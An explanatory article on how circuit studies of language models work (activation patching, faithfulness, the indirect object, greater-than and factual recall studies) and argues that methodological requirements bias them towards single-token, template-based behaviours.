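# Selection bias towards single-token behaviours in circuit studies of language models

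## What is a circuit study, and where can selection bias enter?

In a circuit study, researchers try to explain how a language model produces one particular behaviour by finding the internal parts responsible for it. Developers design a model's training procedure, but the computation inside the model emerges from training, and nobody has a written specification of it. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to recover that computation. Circuit studies are among their most detailed results, and general claims about how language models work often rely on them. But the studies cover a fairly small set of behaviours, which researchers chose partly for convenience. If these behaviours differ systematically from the rest of what models do, the general claims may be wrong because of selection bias.

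### How a language model picks its next word

A language model predicts the next token in a text. A token is often a whole word and sometimes part of one. Most readers would continue the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and so does GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that circuit researchers have studied extensively. To write a longer passage, the model adds its chosen token to the text and predicts again.

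For every token in its vocabulary the model computes a raw score, the logit. It then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of a token = e^(its logit) ÷ sum of e^(logit) over all tokens

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 5 for "Mary", 4 for "the" and 2 for "John". The formula gives them probabilities of about 71%, 26% and 4% respectively. Adding 1 to all three logits would not change these probabilities, because only the gaps between logits matter. The logit for "Mary" is 3 higher than the logit for "John", which makes "Mary" about twenty times as probable, whatever the logit of "the" is.

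The logits come from a stack of layers, each made up of a set of attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it has 144 heads and 12 MLP layers. The model keeps a running list of numbers for each token position. Every head and MLP layer reads from these lists and adds its output to them, and the list at the last position determines the logits.

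Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe different roles for the two parts. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, and brings in a weighted mixture of their information. An MLP layer processes each position separately, often transforming the information already there or retrieving a stored fact. In the example, the name "Mary" appears near the start of the sentence, but the model has to make its prediction at "to". Only attention heads can carry the name between those positions.

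Every component adds to the same running total, so researchers can ask how much a single head contributed to the final scores. Circuit studies depend heavily on this.

### One study, step by step

Researchers represent the model as a graph whose nodes are components, such as heads and MLP layers, and whose edges are the routes by which one component's output reaches another. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for a circuit in GPT-2 small for a behaviour they named indirect object identification, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) described the workflow that this study and several others had followed.

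A circuit study starts with a behaviour, something the model reliably does on a class of inputs. In the example, GPT-2 small names the person who has not just acted. The model must be good at this, or there is little to explain.

One sentence isn't enough for an experiment, so researchers write a template with slots, such as "When [A] and [B] went to the [place], [B] gave a [object] to". They fill the slots with different words to make as many prompts as they need. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 templates and used only names that are a single token long. A behaviour with a dataset like this is called a task.

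Each prompt then needs a partner that differs from it in one respect. For the example sentence, the partner could be "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John". Researchers call the original the clean prompt and its partner the corrupted prompt. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) recommend making the corrupted prompt this way, by swapping in text with the same number of tokens, rather than by the older method of adding random noise to the input. They found that the two methods can identify different components, and they suspect that noise puts the model into states it does not normally enter.

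The choice of partner prompt determines what the experiment can detect. Both sentences above are in English, mention a store and should be completed with a name, so a component that handles any of those things behaves the same on both prompts and the experiment misses it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) discusses several partners for this kind of sentence. Changing the names while keeping the grammar shows where the model represents the names. Putting a third person in the second clause, so that "Alice" gives the drink, identifies the parts of the model that depend on a name occurring twice.

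The next step is to choose a score, usually the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer. The logits above give 5 − 2 = 3 for the clean prompt. If the model treats the two names symmetrically, the same subtraction ("Mary" minus "John") gives −3 for the corrupted prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer this score to probability. A component that adds 2 to one logit may raise that token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point, but it changes the logit difference by 2 either way. The subtraction also cancels any effect that raises both names' logits equally. Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 across 100,000 sentences.

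Once researchers have the prompts and the score, they can intervene on the model using activation patching, which takes three runs. They replace one internal value (an activation) with its value from another prompt and see how the output changes.

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the output of every component.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the score, −3 in the example.
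3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the output of one attention head with the saved output from the clean run.

Suppose the score in the third run is 0. The patch has moved the score halfway from −3 to 3, so the head's effect is 0.5. An effect of 0 would mean that the patch did not change the score, and an effect of 1 would mean that patching this head alone fully restored the clean score. Researchers repeat the third run for every head and average over many prompts.

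Patching also works in the other direction, from the corrupted prompt into the clean one. Copying clean values into the corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted values into the clean run tests whether the behaviour needs that component. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with two components, A and B. If the output requires both, restoring A alone does not restore the behaviour, but corrupting A breaks it. If either one is enough, restoring A restores the behaviour, but corrupting A has no visible effect. A researcher who patches in only one direction can therefore miss part of a circuit.

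The remaining step is to keep only the components that matter. Wang and colleagues did this by hand, working backwards from the logits. Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm that also starts at the output. It tests each connection in turn and removes it if doing so shifts the model's predictions by less than a set threshold. On one task in GPT-2 small, it kept 68 of about 32,000 connections. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) describes a more recent version of the workflow, in which researchers estimate the importance of every connection on every prompt, average the estimates across prompts, and take the smallest set of top-ranked connections that performs well enough. Researchers still need hypotheses and further experiments to work out what each remaining component does.

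### Testing the circuit

A circuit should do the job without help from the rest of the model. To check this, researchers ablate everything outside it, which usually means overwriting those activations with values from the corrupted prompts or with an average over many prompts. Faithfulness is a measure of how closely the circuit alone then reproduces the full model's score. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, use what has become the standard ratio:

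faithfulness = (score of circuit − score of fully ablated model) ÷ (score of full model − score of fully ablated model)

Suppose the full model's average logit difference is 3 and the circuit alone reaches 2.4. If the ablation uses sentences about three unrelated people, the fully ablated model gives Mary and John about equal logits on average, so its score is about 0. Faithfulness is then (2.4 − 0) ÷ (3 − 0) = 0.8. If the ablation uses the swapped sentences instead, the fully ablated model scores −3, and the same circuit score gives (2.4 + 3) ÷ (3 + 3) = 0.9. (In a real experiment the circuit's own score would probably change too.) A value of 1 means that the circuit and the full model have the same average score, and 0 means that the circuit scores no better than the fully ablated model. Values can also fall outside this range.

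Older figures do not always follow this formula. Wang and colleagues subtracted no baseline when they reported a gap of 0.46 between circuit and model, out of 3.56, and concluded that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. Mueller and colleagues compute faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and summarise the resulting curve, to avoid judging a method by a circuit of one arbitrary size. A 2025 research competition adopted the same measures (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025).

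High faithfulness is evidence about what a circuit can support, but the intact model may depend on that circuit only loosely. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) draws this distinction. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the heads that normally copy the right name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. A faithful circuit also may not be the only one. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran a discovery algorithm repeatedly on a copying task and obtained circuits with different connections that, by their tests, carry out the same computation.

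### Where selection bias enters

Selection bias is error that arises when the cases studied differ systematically from the cases one draws conclusions about. For example, someone who estimates a town's fitness by surveying people at the gym will get too high a figure, and surveying more of them will not help. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) uses the term "task selection bias" for a version of this problem in machine learning, in which researchers drift towards safe, familiar tests and the choice of tests then influences which models look good.

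Selection bias can enter a circuit study at two points, the first of which is the choice of behaviour. Conmy and colleagues write that researchers most commonly pick a clearly defined behaviour, since its circuit will be easier to interpret than the mix of circuits behind a vague one. Wang and colleagues say they chose their task because it is linguistically meaningful and a simple algorithm solves it. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this pattern "streetlight interpretability", after the joke about the man who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there. In their view, the simple tasks give a misleading impression of how hard it would be to find a circuit for an arbitrary behaviour, and they note that such attempts have gone less well.

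The practice has a reasonable defence. Wang and colleagues compare their task to a model organism in biology, a species that scientists study closely because much of what they learn carries over to others. The comparison holds if the mechanisms in the easy cases also appear elsewhere, which has to be checked case by case.

Once researchers have chosen a behaviour, bias can enter again through the prompts, answers and scores they use to represent it. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) formally defines a task as a dataset and a score function. If the dataset consists of 15 sentence frames, the task covers only those frames, even if its name suggests something broader. The partner prompts matter as much. Mueller and colleagues point out that if the partner prompt replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name rather than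 simply producing the right name.

The choice of ablation method can also affect a study's results. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that each one's patching method differed from all the others in at least one respect. They showed that such differences can change a circuit's faithfulness score considerably. Rai and colleagues point out that a procedure that averages over all prompts and returns one circuit assumes that every prompt involves the same computation, without checking whether this is so. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results hold for the prompts tested and do not extend to the model's behaviour on others.

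Bias in the choice of behaviours can limit how far a finding generalises. A finding about Mary and John may be sound but not apply to how a model summarises a report or plans an answer. Bias in the choice of prompts, answers and scores can undermine the finding itself, because the circuit may explain only a few sentence frames and one difference between logits, even though it is named after a general ability. Researchers can address the first bias by finding circuits for behaviours that nobody picked for their simplicity, and the second by using new wordings, comparisons and scores to retest behaviours they have already studied.

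Which general beliefs about how language models compute do circuit studies support, and which may instead result from the behaviours, prompts, answers and scores that researchers chose?

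## What do the classic circuit studies have in common?

In 2022 and 2023, researchers published detailed accounts of how GPT models perform three behaviours: naming the right person in a sentence about two people, choosing a year later than a given one, and completing a statement of fact. In each study, they wrote prompts that stop just before the answer, made sure the model usually predicts that answer, and looked for the components responsible for the prediction at that one position. The studies differ in how they scored the model, what they counted as a wrong answer, and whether they identified a circuit.

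### Indirect object identification

Wang and colleagues based all 15 of their templates for GPT-2 small on the sentence about Mary and John. One template reads "Friends [B] and [A] found a [object] at the [place]. [B] gave it to". They used each template with the two opening names in either order. They took the names from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from a hand-made list of 20 common words. Every name, place and object is one token long, which keeps each word of a template at the same position in every sentence. They needed this because they averaged activations position by position.

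The right answer is the name that appears once, and the wrong answer is the name that appears twice. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of sentences, so there were hardly any failures to filter out. The average probability of the right name was 49%.

A simple rule solves the task: list the names so far (Mary, John, John), cross out any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. In their preprint, Wang and colleagues argue that 26 attention heads in seven classes carry out this rule, while the abstract of the 2023 conference version gives 28 heads. The 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144, but each matters only at certain positions in the sentence, so the circuit uses just 1.1% of all head-position pairs.

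For the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the circuit works as follows.

1. At the second "John", three duplicate token heads attend to the first "John". Their output signals that the name has occurred before, and where.
2. Six more heads produce the same signal by a longer route. Two previous token heads copy information about the first "John" to the token after it, "went". Four induction heads, working at the second "John", then attend to "went". Earlier work had identified induction heads as the components that continue a repeated sequence, so this was a new use for a known part.
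3. At "to", four S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) attend to the second "John" and pass the signal on. This lowers the attention that the heads in the next step give to "John".
4. Also at "to", three name mover heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

The other ten heads do not fit the simple rule. Two negative name mover heads lower the logit of whichever name they attend to, and the researchers speculate that this protects the model against confident mistakes. The other eight, called backup name mover heads, take over when the researchers knock out the three main name movers.

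The crossing-out step also works differently from what the rule suggests. The researchers replaced the output of the S-inhibition heads with their output on altered sentences. When the altered sentence used different names but repeated one in the same positions, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. When it repeated the same name but had the first mention in the other position, the logit difference fell to −0.99, so the model now preferred the wrong name. These heads mainly pass on a position in the sentence, and only secondarily the name itself.

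Wang and colleagues tested the circuit in three ways. The first was faithfulness, on which the circuit scored the 87% mentioned above. But a faithful circuit can still leave out a second route that the full model uses to reach the answer.

The second test, completeness, addresses this by knocking out the same set of heads from the circuit and the full model and comparing the two scores. If the circuit contains everything relevant, the scores should stay close whichever heads are missing. They stayed close when the researchers removed heads at random or one whole class at a time. But when they searched head by head for the set that would push the scores furthest apart, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's score. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious meaning. Something outside the 26 heads evidently affects the answer, but the researchers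 did not establish what.

The third test, minimality, checks whether each head is needed. A head passes if removing it changes the score after some set of other heads has been removed. Every head passed, though some changed the score by only about 1%.

The researchers also tried a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the negative and backup name movers. Its score was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's score differed by 0.46. Faithfulness alone would therefore have favoured the simpler circuit, although even random knockouts showed that it was incomplete.

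The circuit also leaves out the MLP layers, which ran normally throughout the experiments. Knocking out any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but knocking out all of them together left the model unable to do the task. The 26-head circuit therefore describes how attention moves information about names, but it relies on MLP computations that the study did not explain.

### Greater-than

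*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) studies a numerical comparison in the same model. Its template produces prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which any two-digit number above 32 can complete. Hanna, Liu and Variengien filled the noun slot from a list of 120 things that can have a duration, such as a war, a dynasty or a pilgrimage.

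The choice of years depended on how GPT-2 splits them into tokens. It splits 1732 into "17" and "32", but multiples of 100 and years in the twentieth century are single tokens because they are common in text. If a prompt ends in "17", the model could continue with "00", but that pair never occurs in normal text, where 1700 is always one token. Hanna and colleagues therefore excluded all single-token years. They also excluded the first and last usable start year of each century, so that every prompt has at least one right and one wrong answer.

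There is no single right answer here, and so no pair of logits to subtract. The score uses probabilities instead, where YY stands for the last two digits of the start year:

probability difference = total probability of years above YY − total probability of years up to and including YY

If the model gives 90% probability to the years 33 to 99 and 8% to the years up to 32, its score is the difference, 0.82. GPT-2 small averaged 0.817 over 10,000 prompts.

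A model that always answered "99" would get a perfect score on this measure without comparing anything, so the researchers added a second one to check that the answer depends on the start year. It is the probability of the year just after YY minus the probability of the year just before it, and for GPT-2 small it averaged 6 percentage points. The main score also gives equal credit to 33 and 99, but the model's probabilities drop off 15 to 20 years after the start year, probably because it has learned roughly how long wars and dynasties last. The researchers explain how the model avoids earlier years but say little about how it chooses among the later ones.

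To find the circuit, Hanna and colleagues used path patching, which Wang and colleagues had introduced. It works like activation patching but replaces a component's output only along a chosen route through the model, which separates the component's direct effect on the logits from its effect through later components. The partner prompts had the same wording but "01" as the last two digits of the start year. A component given "01" in place of "32" will favour all years above 01, including many wrong ones.

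The search led to seven attention heads and GPT-2 small's last four MLP layers (8 to 11, counting from 0). The heads attend from the end of the prompt to the start year's last two digits and pass that information to the MLP layers, which do the comparison. Layers 9 and 10 raise the logits of the years above the start year, and layer 11 raises roughly the next fifty. Layer 8 acts mostly through the later layers. Patching only its direct contribution to the logits reduced performance by 14%, while patching its indirect contribution reduced it by 39%.

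They then fed the real start year to the circuit and "01" to the rest of the model. The score was 72.7%, about nine tenths of the full model's. When they reversed the inputs, the score fell to −36.6%, which means the model could not do the task without the circuit's 11 components.

It is less clear how the MLP layers make the comparison. Hanna and colleagues found that patching most of the 3,072 neurons in layer 10 had almost no effect. None of the important neurons computes greater-than alone, but the ten most important ones together roughly compute it. The model's internal representations also arrange the years in order, much like a number line, but removing the dimensions that carry this order barely changed performance. Hanna and colleagues concluded that the mechanism lies somewhere between memorisation and general arithmetic, partly because the same circuit gives wrong answers on some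 prompts that call for an earlier year.

### Factual recall

The third behaviour is completing a factual statement, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Researchers describe such a fact as a triple of subject (the Space Needle), relation (is located in) and object (Seattle). The prompt contains the subject and relation, and the model has to produce the object. In the other two behaviours, a reader could get the answer by applying a rule to the prompt, but here it has to come from the model's weights.

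In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. To find facts the model could already complete, they gave it sentence beginnings built from a template for each relation, such as "[person] plays the sport of", and let it continue. If the model named the right object before any other capitalised word, they kept the text up to that object as a prompt. They then sampled 1,000 of these prompts. Even on this selected set, the right token had an average probability of only 27%.

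Their method, causal tracing, uses the same three runs as activation patching, but the researchers added random noise to the model's internal representation of the subject's name instead of using a partner prompt. Zhang and Nanda later advised against this older method. The noise lowered the average probability of the right token from 27.0% to 8.5%. The researchers then restored one internal state at a time to its clean value and measured how much of the lost probability came back. The score is the probability of the right token, without subtracting the probability of a wrong answer.

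Two sites stood out. One was the end of the prompt in the last layers, which is unsurprising because the model makes its prediction there. The other was the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers, where restoring the state at layer 15 brought back 8.7 of the 18.6 percentage points that the noise had removed. To separate the effects of MLP and attention layers, the researchers restored the outputs of several neighbouring layers together. At this site the MLP layers brought back up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. Meng and colleagues proposed that middle MLP layers take in a representation of the subject and add its stored properties, and that attention in later layers then copies the result to the end of the prompt.

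This is an average, so individual facts can differ from it. In a prompt about the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", the first word of the name. In a prompt about the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the word "Electric" hardly mattered.

Meng and colleagues also tested their proposal by changing the weights of a single middle MLP layer so that the model would state a new fact, such as a different city for the Space Needle. The edits worked well, even when the researchers reworded the statement. This is weaker evidence for their proposal than it seems, because one can also change a fact by editing places other than those where such methods locate it, as Hase and colleagues showed in 2023 (cited in Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023, *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*).

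Geva and colleagues wanted to explain that discrepancy, so they studied how the model retrieves a fact as well as where it stores it. They used queries from the same dataset on GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). They too kept only prompts that the model completes correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J. The correct next token may be only the first piece of the answer, so if the model splits "Washington", for example, "Wash" counts as the answer and the analysis stops there.

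Their main experiment, attention knockout, uses no partner prompts. Only attention heads move information between positions, so the researchers blocked the last position from attending to chosen words over a few neighbouring layers and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability by up to 60%. Blocking the remaining words, which express the relation, cut it by 35% to 45% at earlier layers. From these and further experiments, they described three steps.

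1. Early MLP layers add many facts about the subject to the representation at the last token of its name.
2. Information about the relation moves to the last position of the prompt.
3. Attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to select one attribute of the subject and bring it to the last position.

To check the first step, they converted the representation at the last subject token into scores over the vocabulary. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "armor". They then measured what share of the top 50 tokens also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, after removing common words. This share rose through the layers to nearly half. Disabling several consecutive early MLP layers cut it by about 88%, while disabling attention in the same layers cut it by less than 30%.

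The third step applied the same conversion to what each attention layer adds at the last position. In 68.2% of queries, the top token of at least one attention layer's output was the answer the model went on to give, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. Attention is therefore the more common route to the answer, but for about a third of the queries this measure does not show attention extracting it.

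Both studies found that the last token of the subject's name matters, but they differ on where the knowledge is. Meng and colleagues emphasised middle MLP layers and treated attention as a copying device, while Geva and colleagues found the enrichment in earlier MLP layers and evidence that attention heads store facts too. In 30.2% of the cases in which GPT-2's attention extracted the answer, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights alone link the subject to the answer, and these links were spread over 150 heads.

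The two factual recall studies trace where information flows and at which stage of the model. Neither group isolated a small set of components and ran it alone, so factual recall has no faithfulness score and no circuit in the sense that the other two behaviours do.

### Where the pattern breaks

The studies use similar prompts but score the results differently, which makes their findings harder to compare. Causal tracing can give credit to effects that would cancel out in a logit difference. For example, if an internal state only carried the information that the subject is an American building, restoring it could make "Seattle" more likely, along with "Chicago" and "Boston", and causal tracing would still count the state as helping to recall the fact.

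Conmy and colleagues compared several earlier circuit studies and found the same variety of scores, including logit difference for indirect objects, probability difference for greater-than, and the negative logarithm of the right token's probability for a copying task in which "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" should continue with "ley". The score covers a whole sequence of outputs in only two cases, one of which is reversing a list of four numbers. Both cases use a tiny transformer that researchers had compiled from a known program. The tasks on trained language models all end in a prediction that researchers can score at a single position.

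Another task on their list is docstring completion. A docstring is the description inside a function in computer code, often with one line for each of the function's arguments. Suppose a function takes the arguments files, obj, state, size, shape and option, in that order, and its docstring has just described "state" and "size". The next argument should be "shape". The model was small, with four attention layers and no MLP layers. Its score was the logit of the right argument minus the highest logit among the wrong ones, which is stricter than comparing it with a single fixed wrong answer. The researchers who found the circuit noticed that the model could also solve the task by counting lines, so they added extra arguments to the function until counting no longer worked. This isolated one method but made the model worse at the task. Eight heads alone then gave the right argument in 42% of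 prompts, compared with 56% for the whole model and 17% for guessing.

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) used multiple-choice questions to try the same methods on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 small. They took the questions from MMLU, a large test of academic and professional knowledge, and kept only six topics on which Chinchilla does particularly well. Each prompt ends with "Answer: (", which makes the model put its prediction on one letter token instead of spreading it over several nearly identical ones.

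The researchers measured how much each component's direct output raises the logit of the right letter, relative to the average of A, B, C and D. The score was designed to exclude how the model recognises that it should answer with a letter. They also did not study how the model knows which answer is true, only how it gets from the right option to that option's letter. They found 45 components (32 attention heads and 13 MLP layers) that account for 80% of the total positive direct effect. They include "correct letter" heads, which attend to the label of the right option and copy it to the output, much as name mover heads copy a name. The 45 components are towards the end of the circuit, and the researchers had only preliminary evidence about the earlier parts. They scaled up the model about 600-fold, but the behaviour was still a choice between four tokens.

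For gender, the usual task is to predict a pronoun. *GKnow* (2026), a benchmark for separating gender bias from factual knowledge of gender, describes pronoun prediction as a frequent choice for mechanistic analysis. Its prompts include "[subject] is nice, isn't", which the model must complete with "she" or "he". The first case study in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) similarly traces how a model continues "The princess lost" with "her", to which it gives a probability of 0.586. The researchers split the model's weights into small parts and found 150 that matter for this prediction. With only those parts active, the probability rose to 1.000. When they disabled the other parts in the way that did the most damage, it fell to 0.443, so the 150 parts do not capture everything relevant.

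The older tasks are also still in use. *Beyond Patching* (2026), which presents a new method for finding circuits, uses an indirect object prompt that ends "Lauren decided to give a kiss to". The prompt follows one of the original 15 templates, and the evaluation replaces activations using sentences with three names, as in the 2022 study. The paper also includes a pronoun task about people's occupations. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2026) trained small models specifically on the indirect object task and found that one with two layers and a single head per layer performs about as well as a model with more heads.

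Researchers also use the classic circuits to judge new methods. Conmy and colleagues treated circuits from earlier studies as the correct answer and measured how well search algorithms recovered them. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* applies a newer tracing tool to greater-than because its circuit is already well understood. A known circuit is a useful check, but passing it shows only that a method works on behaviours that older methods could already handle.

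The table sets the behaviours side by side.

| Behaviour and study | Prompt and answer | Score | Prompts left out | Components found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object (Wang and colleagues) | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" → "Mary" | Logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John" | Names, places and objects longer than one token | 26 heads in GPT-2 small |
| Greater-than (Hanna and colleagues) | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" → "33" or higher | Probability of later years minus probability of the rest | Years that are a single token | 7 heads and 4 MLP layers in GPT-2 small |
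| Factual recall, location (Meng and colleagues) | "The Space Needle is in downtown" → "Seattle" | Probability of the right token | Facts the model does not complete correctly | Middle MLP layers of GPT-2 XL; no isolated circuit |
| Factual recall, retrieval (Geva and colleagues) | "Beats Music is owned by" → "Apple" | Change in probability of the right token | Facts the model does not complete correctly | Three steps in GPT-2 and GPT-J; no isolated circuit |
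| Docstring completion (Conmy and colleagues) | Function with a half-finished docstring → next argument | Logit of the right argument minus the highest wrong one | Prompts solvable by counting lines | 8 heads in a four-layer model |
| Gendered pronoun (*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*) | "The princess lost" → "her" | Probability of "her" | Not applicable (one prompt) | 150 parts of the model's weights |
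| Multiple-choice letter (Lieberum and colleagues) | Question with four options, then "Answer: (" → letter | Logit of the right letter minus the mean for A to D | Topics on which the model does less well | 32 heads and 13 MLP layers in Chinchilla |

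## Why do circuit methods favour such behaviours?

The behaviours in the table above resemble each other partly because researchers looked for the properties they share. In October 2022 Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation behind the indirect object study, published *Help out Redwood Research's interpretability team by finding heuristics*, which asked for more behaviours to investigate and gave three criteria. The behaviour should occur in the model's training text, ideally where a regular expression (a search pattern for text) can find it. A simple heuristic should produce the answer, ideally one that could be written as a Python function. GPT-2 small should follow the heuristic, though it only had to give the expected answer a fairly high probability.

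Redwood rated repeated sequences and acronyms higher on these criteria than the indirect object task. The heuristic for that task is simple, but no easy search pattern finds every sentence it applies to. Readers suggested other behaviours, such as continuing "Lisa is great. I really like" with "her".

Neel Nanda, co-author of two of the patching guides discussed earlier, gave newcomers similar advice. Nanda considers problems most tractable when they resemble an algorithm, end in a single token, have one natural right answer and one natural wrong one, and come up often in training text. Nanda added that researchers want to solve less cherry-picked problems, but recommended learning on easy ones first. The first step of Conmy and colleagues' workflow includes choosing a clearly defined behaviour. They explain that researchers have reverse-engineered small models on all their training inputs,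 but that this is currently intractable for language models, so researchers study one task at a time.

The stated criteria and the methods together set seven requirements for a behaviour. Five follow from how patching works: a single number to score, an answer at one position, a right answer with a natural wrong one, paired prompts of equal length, and a model that usually succeeds. The other two are a simple rule known in advance and a pattern that is frequent in training text. The experiments can run without these two, but the results are much harder to explain.

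### What the score requires

Patching compares a model's output before and after an intervention, so researchers need one number that summarises the output. The number should also respond to small changes. Heimersheim and Nanda warn against discrete scores, such as whether the model's top answer is correct. A component can contribute a lot to the right answer without changing which answer comes first.

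Newer methods make this requirement stricter. Testing tens of thousands of connections one at a time is slow, so researchers often use edge attribution patching, which estimates all the effects from a single pass forwards and backwards through the model:

estimated effect ≈ (activation on the partner prompt − activation on the original prompt) × slope of the score

The slope is how much the score changes per unit of change in the activation. If patching would lower an activation by 0.5 and the slope is 2, the estimated effect is −1. (An activation is a list of numbers, so the method does this for each number and adds the results.) A score that only records right or wrong is flat almost everywhere, so its slope is zero and every connection would seem to have no effect.

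Circuit methods that use gradients need a differentiable score, which rules out most behaviours that only a reader can judge, such as whether an explanation is clear. Researchers could ask a second model to grade the finished text, but the first model has to choose a specific token at every step to produce it. These choices are discrete, so the grade has no usable gradient.

The answer must also appear at one position. *Query Circuits* (2025), which introduces a way to find the circuit behind an individual answer, handles only single-token outputs, "like all existing circuit discovery methods". Longer outputs are harder because each further token takes a new run of the model. A component can affect the tenth token directly, or by changing the third token and so everything after it. According to *Query Circuits*, no study has fully solved how to trace contributions across these runs. The single-token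 requirement excludes almost all uses of language models, since a useful reply is rarely one token long.

The single-token requirement even excludes some short answers, because models split text differently. Rai and colleagues (2026) still restrict addition problems to numbers and results that are single tokens, such as "10 + 50 =" with the answer "60". But many model families have number tokens only for the digits 0 to 9, so "60" is two tokens. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) lists Llama 2, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-3 among them. Rai and colleagues studied three models but have addition results only for Llama-3.1, because Qwen 2.5 splits the numbers and GPT-2 small cannot add. A general claim about how language models add would therefore rest on models that have single tokens for multi-digit numbers.

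The logit difference is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a wrong one, which usually comes from the partner prompt. Zhang and Nanda paired "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "The Colosseum is in", so the score was the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". When they corrupted the prompt with random noise instead, there was no natural wrong answer, so they reused "Rome" from the paired prompts. The logit difference works well when there is one obvious alternative, such as the other name or pronoun, but badly for a request like "Suggest a title for this poem", which has thousands of acceptable answers and no particular wrong one.

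Researchers can avoid specifying a wrong answer by using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much an intervention changes the model's probability distribution over all next tokens. Conmy and colleagues used it in their search algorithm, and on the indirect object task it recovered the known circuit better than the logit difference did. But the KL divergence responds to everything that affects the next token. On a sentence about Mary and John, it can pick up components that make a name likely to come next as well as those that determine which name. It also still measures the prediction at only one position.

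### What the prompts require

Patching one position of a prompt copies in the value from the same position of its partner. If the partner is one token longer, the positions after the extra token no longer line up, and the subtraction in the formula above compares values from unrelated words. This is why Zhang and Nanda swap in text with the same number of tokens.

Averaging over many prompts adds a further constraint. Many automatic methods ignore positions and add up each connection's effects over the whole sentence. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, showed that this distorts the results, because a connection that helps at one position and hurts at another can have a total near zero. On the indirect object task, they ranked connections twice, once allowing this cancellation and once preventing it. The two lists of the top 1% differed in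 17.1% of their entries, compared with 3.9% when they changed only the sample of prompts.

Keeping positions separate solves this, but only if each position means the same thing in every prompt. The greater-than prompts meet this condition because they all come from one template. The indirect object prompts come from 15 templates, but Wang and colleagues identified five kinds of token that occur in all of them, such as the first mention of the repeated name. For less regular data, Haklay and colleagues label stretches of text by role, so "Black Plague" can fill the same slot as "war". They also had language models do the labelling. Labelling by role loosens the requirement, but the prompts must still share the same parts in the same order, which emails and conversations generally do not.

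Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the construction of well-formed prompt pairs the practical bottleneck that has largely confined circuit discovery to a standard set of tasks. Their software, CircuitKIT, can produce partner prompts automatically, for example by replacing one person's name with another's. By default it then drops any pair whose prompts differ in length, so the circuit describes only the remaining prompts. Two of its thirteen algorithms need no partner prompts, but one of its sixteen built-in tasks still cannot be used to find circuits. That task tests whether models follow instructions about the form of their answer, and Seth and colleagues explain that instruction following "has no natural contrastive pair".

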